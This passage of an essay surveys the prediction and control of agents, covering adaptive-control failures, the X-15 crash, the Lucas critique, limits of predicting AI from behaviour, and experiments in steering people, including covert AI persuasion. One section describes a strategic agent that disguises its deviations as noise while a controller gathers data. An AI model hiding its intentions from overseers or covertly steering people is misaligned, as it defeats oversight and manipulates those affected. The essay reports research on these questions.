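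No computer could run this predictor exactly. All the agents also need the same starting beliefs, and each can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Meulemans and colleagues compare the predictor to a neural network trained on records of interacting agents. The network predicts without simulating the regress, but it can be wrong. A controller could perhaps give its own machines the same starting beliefs as itself, but it could hardly count on an agent that wants to escape prediction to share them.

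### Predictors that steer what they predict

In *Prediction and Adaptation in an Evolving Chaotic Environment*, Hübler and Pines simulated simpler agents. The environment is a single number that changes according to the logistic map, the chaotic system that Touchette and Lloyd controlled. The map includes some random noise and a constant that can drift. Each agent fits a model to its recent observations and forecasts the next values. It can also push the number towards a sequence it chooses.

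An agent on its own does best with a limited memory. If it remembers too few observations, noise distorts its model, and if it remembers too many, some of them are outdated. If the constant drifts twice as fast, the best memory is about half as long, other things being equal. In one run the constant suddenly changed, and an agent with a memory of 100 steps needed about 100 steps to recover.

An agent can also predict its environment better by pushing it. In a chaotic environment, the agent's prediction error grows exponentially with the number of steps it predicts ahead, but the error stays bounded once the environment follows the agent's sequence. An agent can therefore gain control first and then predict the environment, because it is causing what happens.

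Two agents often did best when one pushed the environment and the other only watched, because the pushing made the environment steadier and both could then predict it. When both pushed, the environment usually ended up following the more complicated of their two sequences, and the other agent predicted badly until it stopped pushing. For instance, if one agent is driving the environment through a cycle of four values, the other can't impose a cycle of two but may be able to impose a cycle of eight. An agent kept control longest when its sequence was about as complicated as it could be without becoming chaotic. Simpler sequences were easier to displace, and chaotic ones were so hard to predict that the watching agent soon started pushing too.

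The simulations show that two learning predictors can settle into stable roles for a time, though no leader kept its role permanently. This doesn't mean that a leader's advantage must always end, because Hübler and Pines had programmed the agents to keep trying new strategies however well they were doing. The agents' only goal was to predict accurately, however, and neither gained anything by being unpredictable, unlike the evader in matching pennies.

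### When a controller keeps its advantage

More computing power gives a controller a lasting advantage if the evader's choices follow a rule. A controller who knows that the evader uses fictitious play, and knows its starting beliefs, can calculate the evader's next move and win every round, except perhaps those where the evader is indifferent between moves. The advantage lasts until the evader changes its method, and it disappears if the evader switches to flipping a fair coin.

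More data helps if the controller can collect it faster than the player changes. Suppose a player goes right 55 percent of the time. After 400 rounds, the observed share typically varies by about 2.5 percentage points by chance, so the five-point bias is only starting to stand out. If the player changes habits every hundred rounds, most of the controller's data will be out of date by then. Records of many other players could make up for this, but only if those players behave like this one.

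A controller can keep its forecasts secret longest if it watches without acting, because its actions can reveal them. In Foster and Young's theorem, players fail to predict each other because their actions reveal their forecasts. The theorem also depends on players not knowing each other's payoffs, so secrecy about payoffs can work against the controller.

The controller's most common advantage may be that the player has little reason to evade prediction. Suppose the left door is worth 10 points to the player and the right door 8. Choosing by coin toss yields an average of 9 points per round, one fewer than always going left. If the controller's correct predictions reduce the player's score by less than one point per round, the player does better to remain predictable.

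In coordination games, players gain by fitting in with each other, so each may want the other to predict them. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, answers Nachbar by pointing out that players need to be able to learn only the best strategies, not every strategy on a list. Norman shows that Bayesian players can then learn an equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games.

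Even shared aims don't guarantee success. Suppose both players win when the pennies match, and both have Nachbar's list of three strategies. If one opens with heads and the other with tails, each may copy the other's first move forever, so the pennies never match. Nachbar accepts that real players would probably find a way to talk to each other.

The theorems don't show how often real agents meet these conditions. To find out, researchers could pair learning agents with predictors over thousands of rounds and separately vary the predictor's computing power, its data, whether the agent sees the forecasts, and how much the agent gains by evading prediction. Machines that play guessing games against people provide some of this evidence. It would be most informative to measure whether the predictor still beats chance after the agent has had a good reason to evade it, a reliable source of randomness,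 and enough time to learn to use that randomness.

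## What unmodelled behaviour does to control

Engineers use "unmodelled behaviour" or "the residual" to mean whatever a model leaves out. If a controller predicts a player correctly nine times out of ten, the residual is the tenth it gets wrong. The residual's effect on control depends on its cause as well as its size.

Suppose a controller is meant to keep a running total at zero. In each round it subtracts half the current total, and the agent then adds an amount that the controller's model doesn't include.

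If the agent adds or subtracts 1 depending on a coin toss, the residual is bounded noise. Without corrections, the total would typically be about 10 away from zero after a hundred rounds. With corrections, its typical distance from zero settles at about 1.2, even though the controller can't predict any of the tosses.

The agent might instead push back against each correction with 120 percent of the correction's force. The controller's own actions then excite the residual. If the total is 10, the controller subtracts 5, the agent adds 6, and the total becomes 11. It grows by 10 percent every round, so a total of 1 passes 100 within fifty rounds. A stronger correction makes the total grow faster. If the controller subtracts the whole 10, the agent adds 12, and the total becomes 12.

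A residual is strategic when the agent chooses its deviations for their effect on the controller. If the agent can add or subtract at most 1 per round, the most it can do is hold the total at 2, because the controller removes 1 each round and the agent puts it back. But the agent may also make its deviations look like coin flips while the controller is collecting data, and start pushing the total later.

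### The small-gain condition

Engineers can sometimes guarantee that a loop is stable without knowing what the residual is. They need a limit on the residual's gain, which is the largest factor by which it can magnify any signal. By the small-gain condition, the whole loop is stable if the residual and the rest of the loop are each stable on their own and the product of their gains is below one.

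A disturbance goes around the loop like an echo. Suppose the residual has a gain of 0.4 and the rest of the loop has a gain of 2, so their product is 0.8. A disturbance of size 1 comes back no larger than 0.8, then no larger than 0.64, and so on. The original disturbance and all its returns add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. If a stronger controller response raises the gain of the rest of the loop to 4, the product becomes 1.6 and the total is no longer guaranteed to stay finite.

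In the running-total example, the rest of the loop has a gain of 1 because the controller eventually removes exactly as much as the agent adds. The condition therefore guarantees stability if the agent pushes back with less than the full force of each correction. A total of 10 falls to 9 when the agent pushes back with 80 percent of that force, but the total grows at 120 percent, where the condition doesn't guarantee stability.

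A gain is a worst case over all possible signals, so the guarantee holds even if the agent chooses its reactions strategically, provided it can't exceed the limit. But it only guarantees that the effects stay bounded. If the product of the gains is 0.99, a disturbance can still grow a hundredfold. Relying on the guarantee also requires knowing the limit. Engineers can measure how an aircraft wing responds to vibration, but it is much harder to establish how strongly a person could react to an order.

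### How an adaptive controller can destabilise itself

If a controller with fixed responses is stable without noise, it stays stable when bounded noise is added. This isn't always true of an adaptive controller, which changes its own responses as it learns. By the end of the 1970s, engineers had proved several adaptive designs stable, but only by assuming they knew the basic structure of the system being controlled. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that such designs can become unstable when this assumption is slightly wrong.

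Engineers call the system under control the plant. The plant in this example is

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

where s is a variable that engineers use to describe how a system responds to fast and slow signals. The first fraction describes a first-order plant, whose response to a disturbance fades over about a second. The second fraction adds two "poles", which describe responses that fade about fifteen times faster. The controller's model leaves these out. This looks harmless, because the second fraction is very close to 1 for slow signals.

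The controller has two adjustable gains, one multiplying the command it receives and the other multiplying the plant's measured output. It is meant to make the plant respond to commands like a reference model, 3/(s + 3). If the plant were first-order, a command gain of 1.5 and an output gain of −1 would match the reference model exactly. To find these values, the controller changes each gain at a rate proportional to the current error times the signal that the gain multiplies. The proofs guarantee that this method works for a first-order plant.

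Rohrs and colleagues simulated the full plant with starting gains of 1.14 and −0.65, which would have kept it stable if they had stayed fixed. The command was 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t, a small constant plus an oscillation at about 2.6 cycles per second. A first-order plant never lags more than a quarter of a cycle behind its input. The two fast poles increase the lag to half a cycle (180 degrees) at this frequency, so a correction that should reduce the error increases it. The error also oscillates in step with the signals in the adjustment rule, so their product has a nonzero average and the gains keep growing. In the simulation, the gains and the output's oscillation grew steadily until the system became violently unstable. When the command was 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8.0t, the lag was 133 degrees and the simulation showed no instability.

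Restricting the controller to slow commands would prevent this failure, but a persistent disturbance can cause another. With a constant command of 2.0 and a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t in the measured output, the output seemed to settle while the output gain drifted until the system became unstable. The same thing happened with a command of zero and a constant disturbance of 3.0. When the command is zero, the error equals the measured output, so the rule changes the output gain at a rate proportional to minus the square of the measured output, and the gain can only fall. A first-order plant would remain stable however far the gain fell, but this plant becomes unstable once the gain falls below about −17.

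A smaller disturbance only postpones the failure. Halving the part of it that reaches the output makes the time until failure about four times as long, which would matter most for control meant to last for centuries.

Rohrs and colleagues trace both failures to the adjustment rule, which they prove has infinite gain, meaning that it magnifies some signals more and more the longer it runs. The small-gain condition therefore cannot guarantee stability here, because an infinite gain times even a tiny residual is more than one. The original proofs relied instead on a limit on the plant's lag, which the fast poles exceed.

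Failing the small-gain condition doesn't make a loop unstable, as the simulation at 8.0 radians per second shows. The condition can be very conservative even for fixed gains. At an output gain of −3, the residual in this plant has a gain of about 1.16 and the rest of the loop about 0.86. Their product is 0.99, just below the limit of 1 that guarantees stability. The plant stays stable until the output gain reaches about −17, but an engineer who knew only the residual's gain couldn't know that.

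### What the remedies require

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers couldn't use the existing adaptive algorithms with confidence. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (2005), Anderson describes their counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all such algorithms. Anderson agrees that engineers had good reason to distrust adaptive control, but thinks explaining its failures and finding remedies can restore their confidence.

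One of these failures is bursting, in which a system runs smoothly for a long time and then suddenly oscillates. It can happen when the command is so steady that the data no longer determine the right gains. The gains then drift until the loop becomes unstable. The oscillation provides the data needed to correct them, and the controller recovers, but then the gains start to drift again. Engineers can prevent this by varying the command enough to keep the data informative. For the plant in the counterexample, they would have to vary it slowly, because fast signals excite the poles that the model omits.

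Anderson also discusses multiple-model adaptive control. Engineers prepare several models of the plant and a controller for each, and the system switches to the controller whose model best fits the recent data. This can keep the gains from drifting to values nobody has checked, but it works only if at least one model is close enough to the real plant.

Another approach, from Nguyen's *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, changes the adjustment rule by adding a term that pulls each gain back as it grows. For the plant in the counterexample, this term's strength must be at least 0.117. At 0.426 the loop has a comfortable safety margin, but it no longer follows the reference model exactly. In the limit of very fast adaptation, a constant command of 1 produces an output of about 0.90 instead of the reference model's 1.

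In another of Nguyen's examples, a delay of 0.002 seconds destabilises a standard adaptive controller. The modified controller tolerates delays of up to 0.28 seconds, but its output settles at 1.5 instead of the target of 1. Engineers can also make the controller ignore small errors, or confine its gains to a fixed range. Nguyen accepts that such methods don't entirely remove the problem if engineers don't fully understand the uncertainty. Designers can make a controller tolerate a residual they haven't modelled, but they still need to know something about it, such as how strong or how fast it can be.

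### The crash of the X-15-3

An adaptive controller contributed to a death in 1967. The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew to the edge of space. Two of the three aircraft had conventional stability systems, while the X-15-3 had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. According to Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky's *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, the MH-96 raised its gains until it detected signs of instability, then lowered them. This made the plane respond well at very different speeds and altitudes, and pilots generally rated it at least as highly as the other two. But the controller also operated close to instability by design.

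*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timeline of the fatal flight on 15 November. Electrical arcing from an experimental probe began one minute after launch and disturbed the aircraft's systems for nearly three minutes. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, reported malfunction lights, but ground control kept telling him the flight looked good. The plane slowly turned away from its direction of travel, and at 10:34:01 Adams reported a spin.

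The plane came out of the spin after three turns and went into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The plane started to break up 17 seconds after that. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call this the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

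Later accounts differ on how much the controller was to blame. According to NASA's history of the accident, the investigating board thought Adams had let the plane deviate because he was distracted, misread a display and possibly had vertigo. In that account, the MH-96 then caused the plane to break up.

Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight, representing the electrical fault as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in the control surface on the right wing. The simulated plane drifted off its heading and went into a spinning dive because the MH-96's gains no longer suited the plane. A modern adaptive controller completed the same simulated flight safely, and they conclude that it would have flown all 200 X-15 missions without an accident.

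This conclusion is too strong. Dydek and colleagues had no recorded flight data from the crash, and unlike the real plane, their simulated one never recovered from its spin. They also designed the new controller to handle the same fault they then simulated, a loss of effectiveness in the control surfaces. The test shows that a controller can cope with a fault its designers anticipated, but it could still fail when faced with one they didn't.

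Barshi and colleagues spread the blame more widely. Managers hadn't required tests of the probe under flight conditions, the aircraft's design and ground control failed to alert Adams to the danger, and his workload was very high. They find no evidence that disorientation affected him during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. But they attribute the final destruction of the plane to the MH-96's oscillations, which Adams would probably have prevented if he had disengaged the system when he switched to manual control.

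Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near maximum gain. Their mistake was to rely on a pilot to remember to switch the system off in an emergency. Interest in adaptive control continued after the accident. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes a control system for the Space Launch System rocket that borrows concepts from the X-15.

### When a new policy makes an old model fail

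A model can fit all the available data and still fail when the controller starts to use the model. Anderson makes this point about adaptive control, where a model identified from data is valid only for a restricted range of controllers.

For example, suppose engineers collect data from the plant in the counterexample, using a fixed output gain of −1 and slow commands. A first-order model fits these data fairly well. According to the model, an output gain of −20 would make the plant correct its errors much faster. But if the engineers switch to −20, the real plant will oscillate with growing swings, because the stronger feedback excites the fast poles. The plant hasn't changed, but the data collected under the old controller gave the engineers little evidence about those poles.

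The economist Robert Lucas raised a related problem in 1976, now called the Lucas critique. Governments were using patterns in past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that these patterns depend on how people make decisions, and that people decide differently when they expect a different policy.

Suppose unemployment is 5 percent when inflation matches people's expectations, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation. People have long expected inflation of 2 percent, and actual inflation has varied randomly around it. A statistician would find that unemployment is half a point lower for each extra point of inflation. The government might conclude that inflation of 6 percent would cut unemployment to 3 percent. It might do so at first, but the pattern the statistician correctly measured depended on people expecting 2 percent inflation. Once the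 new policy leads them to expect 6 percent, unemployment returns to 5 percent.

Anderson's problem and Lucas's need different precautions. An engineer can change the gain in small steps and collect new data after each one, stopping if the plant begins to oscillate. Small steps are less reliable with people, who may react to an announcement before the policy begins, or take years to change their expectations, so that the early data look reassuring. Lucas's approach was to model what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the technology available to them. In this example, that means finding the rule about unexpected inflation, which holds under both policies. But economists can be wrong about which features will stay the same, and a controller that tries to change people's preferences can't treat those as fixed.

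### What past behaviour leaves open

Even an agent with stable goals and an accurate understanding of its surroundings may be unpredictable in new conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer can infer about such an agent from its decisions and their results.

They assume the agent acts as if it has a model of how the world works and chooses whatever that model predicts will be best. They also assume the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it. The environment then changes. The agent is weakly predictable in the new environment if there is at least one decision it would not make under any model consistent with the observer's data. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but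 one in this way.

In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Out of 100 patients, 40 naturally have good blood pressure. Treatment A would help 20 of these patients, and treatment B would help all 40. The AI has this information, and it also has information on how the other 60 respond to each treatment at their usual blood pressure. Doctors now give all 100 patients a second drug that makes their blood pressure good.

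The original 40 respond to the treatments as before. But nobody has seen how the other 60 respond when their blood pressure is good, so the AI could believe that a treatment would help any number of them, from none to all.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Helped among the 40 with naturally good blood pressure | 20 | 40 |
| Fewest the AI could expect to help out of 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Most the AI could expect to help out of 100 | 80 | 100 |

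In the worst case for B, the AI expects B to help 40 patients and A to help 80, a difference of −0.4 per patient. In the worst case for A, it expects A to help 20 and B to help 100, a difference of −0.8. The observer could rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's worst case were above zero, because the other would then be better in every possible model. Since both worst cases are negative, the AI isn't even weakly predictable. Bellot and colleagues describe two models that fit all the data. In one, B helps 80 patients and A helps 20, and in the other, A helps 80 and B helps 40.

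The observer could predict the AI if the new conditions were more familiar. Suppose 90 of the 100 patients naturally had good blood pressure, and A helped 30 of those 90 while B helped 80. With the second drug, the AI could expect A to help at most 40 of the 100 patients and B to help at least 80, so the observer could rule out A. Because there are only two treatments, ruling out A also makes the AI strongly predictable.

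The observer can rule out less under weaker assumptions. If the AI's beliefs about the original environment can differ slightly from the truth, the worst cases fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88 in one calculation. If the AI pursues its own measure of health, which is guaranteed to match only 90 percent of the good outcomes, the worst cases are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, but not what, they cannot rule out any decision, however much past behaviour they have seen.

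Bellot and colleagues also prove that watching the agent in more environments can narrow the range of possibilities. A controller could therefore let the AI treat a few patients who take the second drug and see which treatment it chooses. This works well when the first mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. The results apply only to observers who rely on behaviour. Someone who could inspect the AI's model directly might learn what it expects for the other 60 patients without running the trial.

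### Whether unpredictability shows freedom

Some people may see the part of an agent's behaviour that no model can predict as evidence of free will. They argue that a free agent must be able to do otherwise. If someone could work out from the past exactly what the agent would do, then only one choice was ever open to it, so a free choice must be unpredictable.

But even if every free choice is unpredictable, something can be unpredictable without being free. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom will decay, yet its decay isn't a choice. A player whose hand sometimes jerks towards the wrong door is harder to predict than one with a steady hand, but has less control over the choice.

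The premise that free choices must be unpredictable is also doubtful. A woman who always keeps her promises is predictable because she governs herself well, and she wouldn't seem freer if she unpredictably broke three promises in a hundred.

A defender could reply that she keeps her promises freely because she formed her character through earlier choices that nobody could have predicted. Robert Kane, one of Frankfurt's critics, holds a similar view. He thinks that some undetermined choices shape a person's character, and that the predictable actions that follow inherit the freedom of those choices. On this view, though, she can act freely today without leaving any residual, so the size of the residual is a poor guide to whether she is acting freely.

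The residual also depends on the observer. Suppose a controller misses 10 percent of a player's choices, buys a better camera and then misses only 2 percent. The player hasn't changed, so it would be odd to conclude that the player has lost most of their freedom. Even if a defender of the argument counts as free only the choices that no possible information could predict, failed predictions can't identify those choices, because a better model might have succeeded. According to Ismael's work on embedded predictors, a predictor inside the world can fail even if the world is deterministic.

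A residual can support the more modest claim that the agent responds to reasons. Suppose a controller's model predicts that the player will go left, but the player goes right only on days when a friend has asked for the right-hand prize. These exceptions are better evidence of choice than random movements would be. But once the controller discovers the pattern, it can predict the exceptions by adding the friend's requests to its model. The evidence that the player was acting for reasons then comes from behaviour the controller can explain.

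### Finding out which kind of residual an agent has

A controller can test whether its own actions cause its model's errors by choosing at random when to act. Suppose it tosses a coin before each of 400 rounds to decide whether to intervene, and its model is wrong in 28 of the 200 rounds with an intervention and 12 of the 200 without one. If the errors were noise, the two error rates should be about equal, but they are 14 and 6 percent. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 3 points, so a gap of 8 suggests that the interventions cause some of the errors.

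The controller can then vary the strength and timing of its actions. In the counterexample, changing the command's frequency from 8.0 to 16.1 radians per second revealed the fast poles. Such tests should start with weak signals, because a strong one may cause the failure the controller is meant to prevent. If the residual doesn't depend on the controller's actions, stronger corrections may help, up to the limit set by sensor noise. By Touchette and Lloyd's bound, the controller can reduce the remaining uncertainty only with more information or better actions.

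To detect strategy, the controller has to change what the agent knows or stands to gain while keeping its own actions the same. If the controller pays the player for each wrong prediction and errors rise, the player is responding to the incentive. Errors caused by fast poles or random jerks wouldn't change with the payment.

If the errors don't rise, the controller has learned less, because the player may have no interest in evading prediction, may not have found out how, or may have recognised the test and decided to wait. Mixing unannounced tests into ordinary rounds makes them harder to recognise. But Bellot and colleagues' results imply that tests in familiar conditions may not reveal what the player would do in conditions the controller has never tried.

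## How well people have been predicted and steered in experiments

Experiments on people usually test either prediction or steering. To test prediction, researchers forecast what people will do, leave them alone and compare the forecast with what happens. To test steering, researchers choose a target, intervene and measure how many people reach it.

### Guessing machines

In the 1950s, D. W. Hagelbarger of Bell Labs built a machine that played matching pennies against people. His paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, presents it as a step towards computers that could adjust to telephone customers' changing needs. His colleague Claude Shannon built a simpler version. According to Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023), the machine secretly predicts whether the player will move a lever left or right. The machine scores a point if it predicts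 correctly, and otherwise the player does.

Shannon's machine used players' habits to predict their choices. It distinguished eight situations, based on whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether the player had switched sides between them. If the player had responded the same way the last two times a situation came up, the machine predicted that response again. Otherwise it guessed at random. LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* quotes Shannon's remark that the machine was "aimed more nearly at Poe's method of play than von Neumann's". John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, recommended playing at random, while a boy in Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Purloined Letter" wins a guessing game by working out how his opponents think.

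*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) re-creates both machines in software and confirms that Shannon's beats Hagelbarger's. A more recent program for the same game beat 27 of 30 volunteers. But a machine can win most of its games without predicting people well, since one that guessed right only 57 percent of the time would win about nine in ten games of 100 rounds.

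A player who knew Shannon's rule could also use it to beat the machine. In each of the eight situations, the player would respond one way twice, then the other way twice, and so on. After two matching responses, the machine predicts a third and is wrong. After two different responses, it guesses and is right half the time. The player therefore wins three-quarters of the rounds, though few people could keep track of all eight situations in their heads.

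### Detecting a movement before it happens

In 2016, Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tried to predict movements from brain activity. Many voluntary movements follow a slow build-up of electrical activity called the readiness potential, which electrodes on the scalp can detect. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes the experiment as a game. After a green light came on, participants waited about two seconds and could then press a button with their foot whenever they liked. They earned points if they pressed it before a red stop signal came on.

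At first, the red light came on at random. The researchers used brain recordings from these rounds to train a computer to detect the readiness potential. The computer then turned on the light whenever it detected a movement coming. According to *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review by the same research group, people could still cancel the movement if the light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have started, but they moved anyway if it came on later.

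For most of the build-up, then, the signal shows what a person will do if nothing intervenes. In the last fifth of a second, a warning can no longer stop the movement, just as it can't stop MacKay's sneeze. Even then, the computer predicted only whether and when a foot would move, and it made mistakes. The point of no return also varies from one movement to the next. The Berlin group therefore warns against using the signal to trigger critical actions, because people would lose the chance to change their minds.

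### Where people will be

Forecasts further ahead have to rely on routine. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (2010), Song, Qu and colleagues studied three months of records from 50,000 mobile phone users. Each call revealed the nearest phone tower, which located the user to within about three square kilometres. They estimated that the best possible forecaster could correctly predict a typical user's location in 93 percent of hours.

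This figure is a ceiling that Song and colleagues calculated from entropy. A typical user had about 0.8 bits of uncertainty per hour, compared with 6 bits for someone who moved at random among 64 locations. If a forecaster is right with probability p about a person who visits N places, then

uncertainty ≤ H(p) + (1 − p) × log2(N − 1)

where H(p) is the uncertainty about whether the forecast is right, and the last term is the most uncertainty there can be about where the person is if it's wrong. With p at 0.93 and N at 64, the two terms are about 0.37 and 0.42 bits, which add up to the measured 0.8. A more accurate forecaster would leave less uncertainty than the records contain.

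A much simpler forecast, which always named the place where the user was most often found at that hour of the week, was right about 70 percent of the time. It did best at night, when most people were at home. The location data had large gaps because a typical user had no call in about 70 percent of hours, so Song and colleagues had to estimate what a complete record would show. They checked their method on 100 users whose location they knew every hour.

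*From A to B* (2016), which used GPS data from 604 people, argues that such high ceilings mostly reflect how long people stay in one place. If someone moves three times a day, always guessing that they are where they were an hour ago will be right for 21 hours out of 24, or 87.5 percent of the time, but wrong about every move. These guesses would not help a controller who wants to know where the person will go next. *From A to B* finds that a person's next place is considerably harder to predict than their location in the next hour.

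### How lives turn out

Even rich data may give little help in predicting people's lives several years ahead. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families when a child was 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had up to 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine, and the outcomes for half the families. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

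The score, R², is 0 for a forecaster who predicts the average for every family and 1 for a perfect forecaster. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At 0.2, the typical error is about 11 percent smaller than from predicting the average, and at 0.05 it is less than 3 percent smaller. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries.

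The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, and most teams made large errors about the same families. This suggests that better methods alone wouldn't have helped much with these data. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues later interviewed 40 families to find out why such predictions go wrong (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). They conclude that people who make high-stakes decisions should expect life outcomes to be hard to predict, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

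Accuracy alone would have been a poor measure of how well evictions were predicted. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that only 6 percent of families in the training data had been evicted. Someone who predicted that no family would be evicted would be right for about 94 percent of the families but miss every eviction.

Some outcomes are easier to predict. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958, and found that language models could predict the writers' cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. An essay shows some of the abilities being predicted, but no comparable sign that a landlord will evict the writer's family six years later.

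### AI models of people

Language models can also predict choices in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024; final version 2025) trained one, called Centaur, on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data better than existing psychological models did. It also worked on some tasks that differed from those it was trained on.

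*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it doesn't propose a mechanism that produces the choices and could probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. A controller can use a forecast without knowing the mechanism, but it then has less reason to trust the forecast once its own actions change the conditions. Lucas found the same problem with economic policy.

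Other researchers build "digital twins", which are language models supplied with detailed information about one person. One early study made twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and reported 85 percent relative accuracy on a social survey. Relative accuracy is how often the twins match people's answers, divided by how often people give the same answers when they retake the survey. For example, if people repeat 80 percent of their answers and their twins match 68 percent, the relative accuracy is 68/80, or 85 percent.

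*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a larger set of tests with weaker results. The twins' answers correlated with the real people's at only 0.20 on average, so they accounted for about 4 percent of the differences between people. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model without the personal information. A twin can often match a person's answer by giving the most common one, but this doesn't help a controller who needs to know how that person differs from others.

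A twin that gives the same answers as its person might still react differently to new conditions. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) therefore also tests whether the questions in a personality inventory relate to the underlying traits in the same way for twins as for people. A controller who tried out prizes or messages on a twin would need such evidence before relying on the results.

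### Steering choices with rewards

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) reports the steering experiment most like the game with two doors. Participants repeatedly chose between a left square and a right square, and a smiley face showed when they had won a cent. Before each choice, a program decided which squares would pay. The aim was to get people to choose one square, the target, as often as possible. The program had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it couldn't make the target pay every time.

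The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate 484 people who had played a similar game, then trained the program against this imitation. The program got the imitation to choose the target 76.4 percent of the time. The researchers then tested the program on 157 new people, who chose the target 70 percent of the time on average. The baseline might be 50 percent because the rewards were equal, but the researchers didn't measure it in a separate control group.

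In simulations, the program often began by rewarding the target repeatedly. Once the simulated player had settled on the target, the program assigned rewards to the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it, which used up those rewards without the player seeing them. If the player tried the other square, the program briefly rewarded the target more often. These tactics depended on a good model of the player. A program trained on people got a standard learning algorithm to choose the target only 55.2 percent of the time.

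*Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 follow-up, analyses the steering with much smaller networks. It concludes that the program changes the preference people drift towards when they receive no reward, rather than pushing their choices one at a time. It also proposes a way to check whether a reward schedule is steering people.

Dezfouli and colleagues ran two more experiments. In the first, 139 people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. A program that rearranged the symbols, without seeing anyone's responses, raised the average number of errors in 350 rounds from 9.5 to 11.7. In the second, people chose how much money to entrust to a program, which received three times that amount and decided how much to return. When the researchers trained the program to maximise its own earnings, it returned a lot at first to win trust, then returned less, and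 kept everything in the last round. When they trained it to be fair, it steered people towards investments that let both sides earn similar amounts.

### Changing opinions in conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main studies, participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. A control group talked to a chatbot about something non-political. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points further than the control conversation did. AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

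The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. In a separate study, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the control conversation, and professional fundraisers by about 7 pence.

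Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the effect of talking to an AI on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A controller who wanted the change to last would therefore have to keep persuading people, but people rarely choose to have long political conversations with a chatbot.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks, then randomly assigned them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income (regular payments from the government to everyone) whenever it could do so naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation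 at the end.

On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, eight weeks of covert influence shifted support by an estimated 1 percentage point in the intended direction. The uncertainty ranged from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on this question could be zero. The open conversation shifted support by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was small but detectable, about a tenth the size of the open one.

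The chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was meant to persuade never saw the topic, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions about the economy. But the rarity of the messages doesn't fully explain the result, because people whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with few openings, and their views shifted no further. The covert messages were also brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

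In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that nobody has found the strong effects from these studies outside experiments. A plausible reason, based on the experiment by Velez and colleagues, is that the conversations that change minds seldom happen unless someone arranges them. Velez and colleagues add that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

### What an average says about one person

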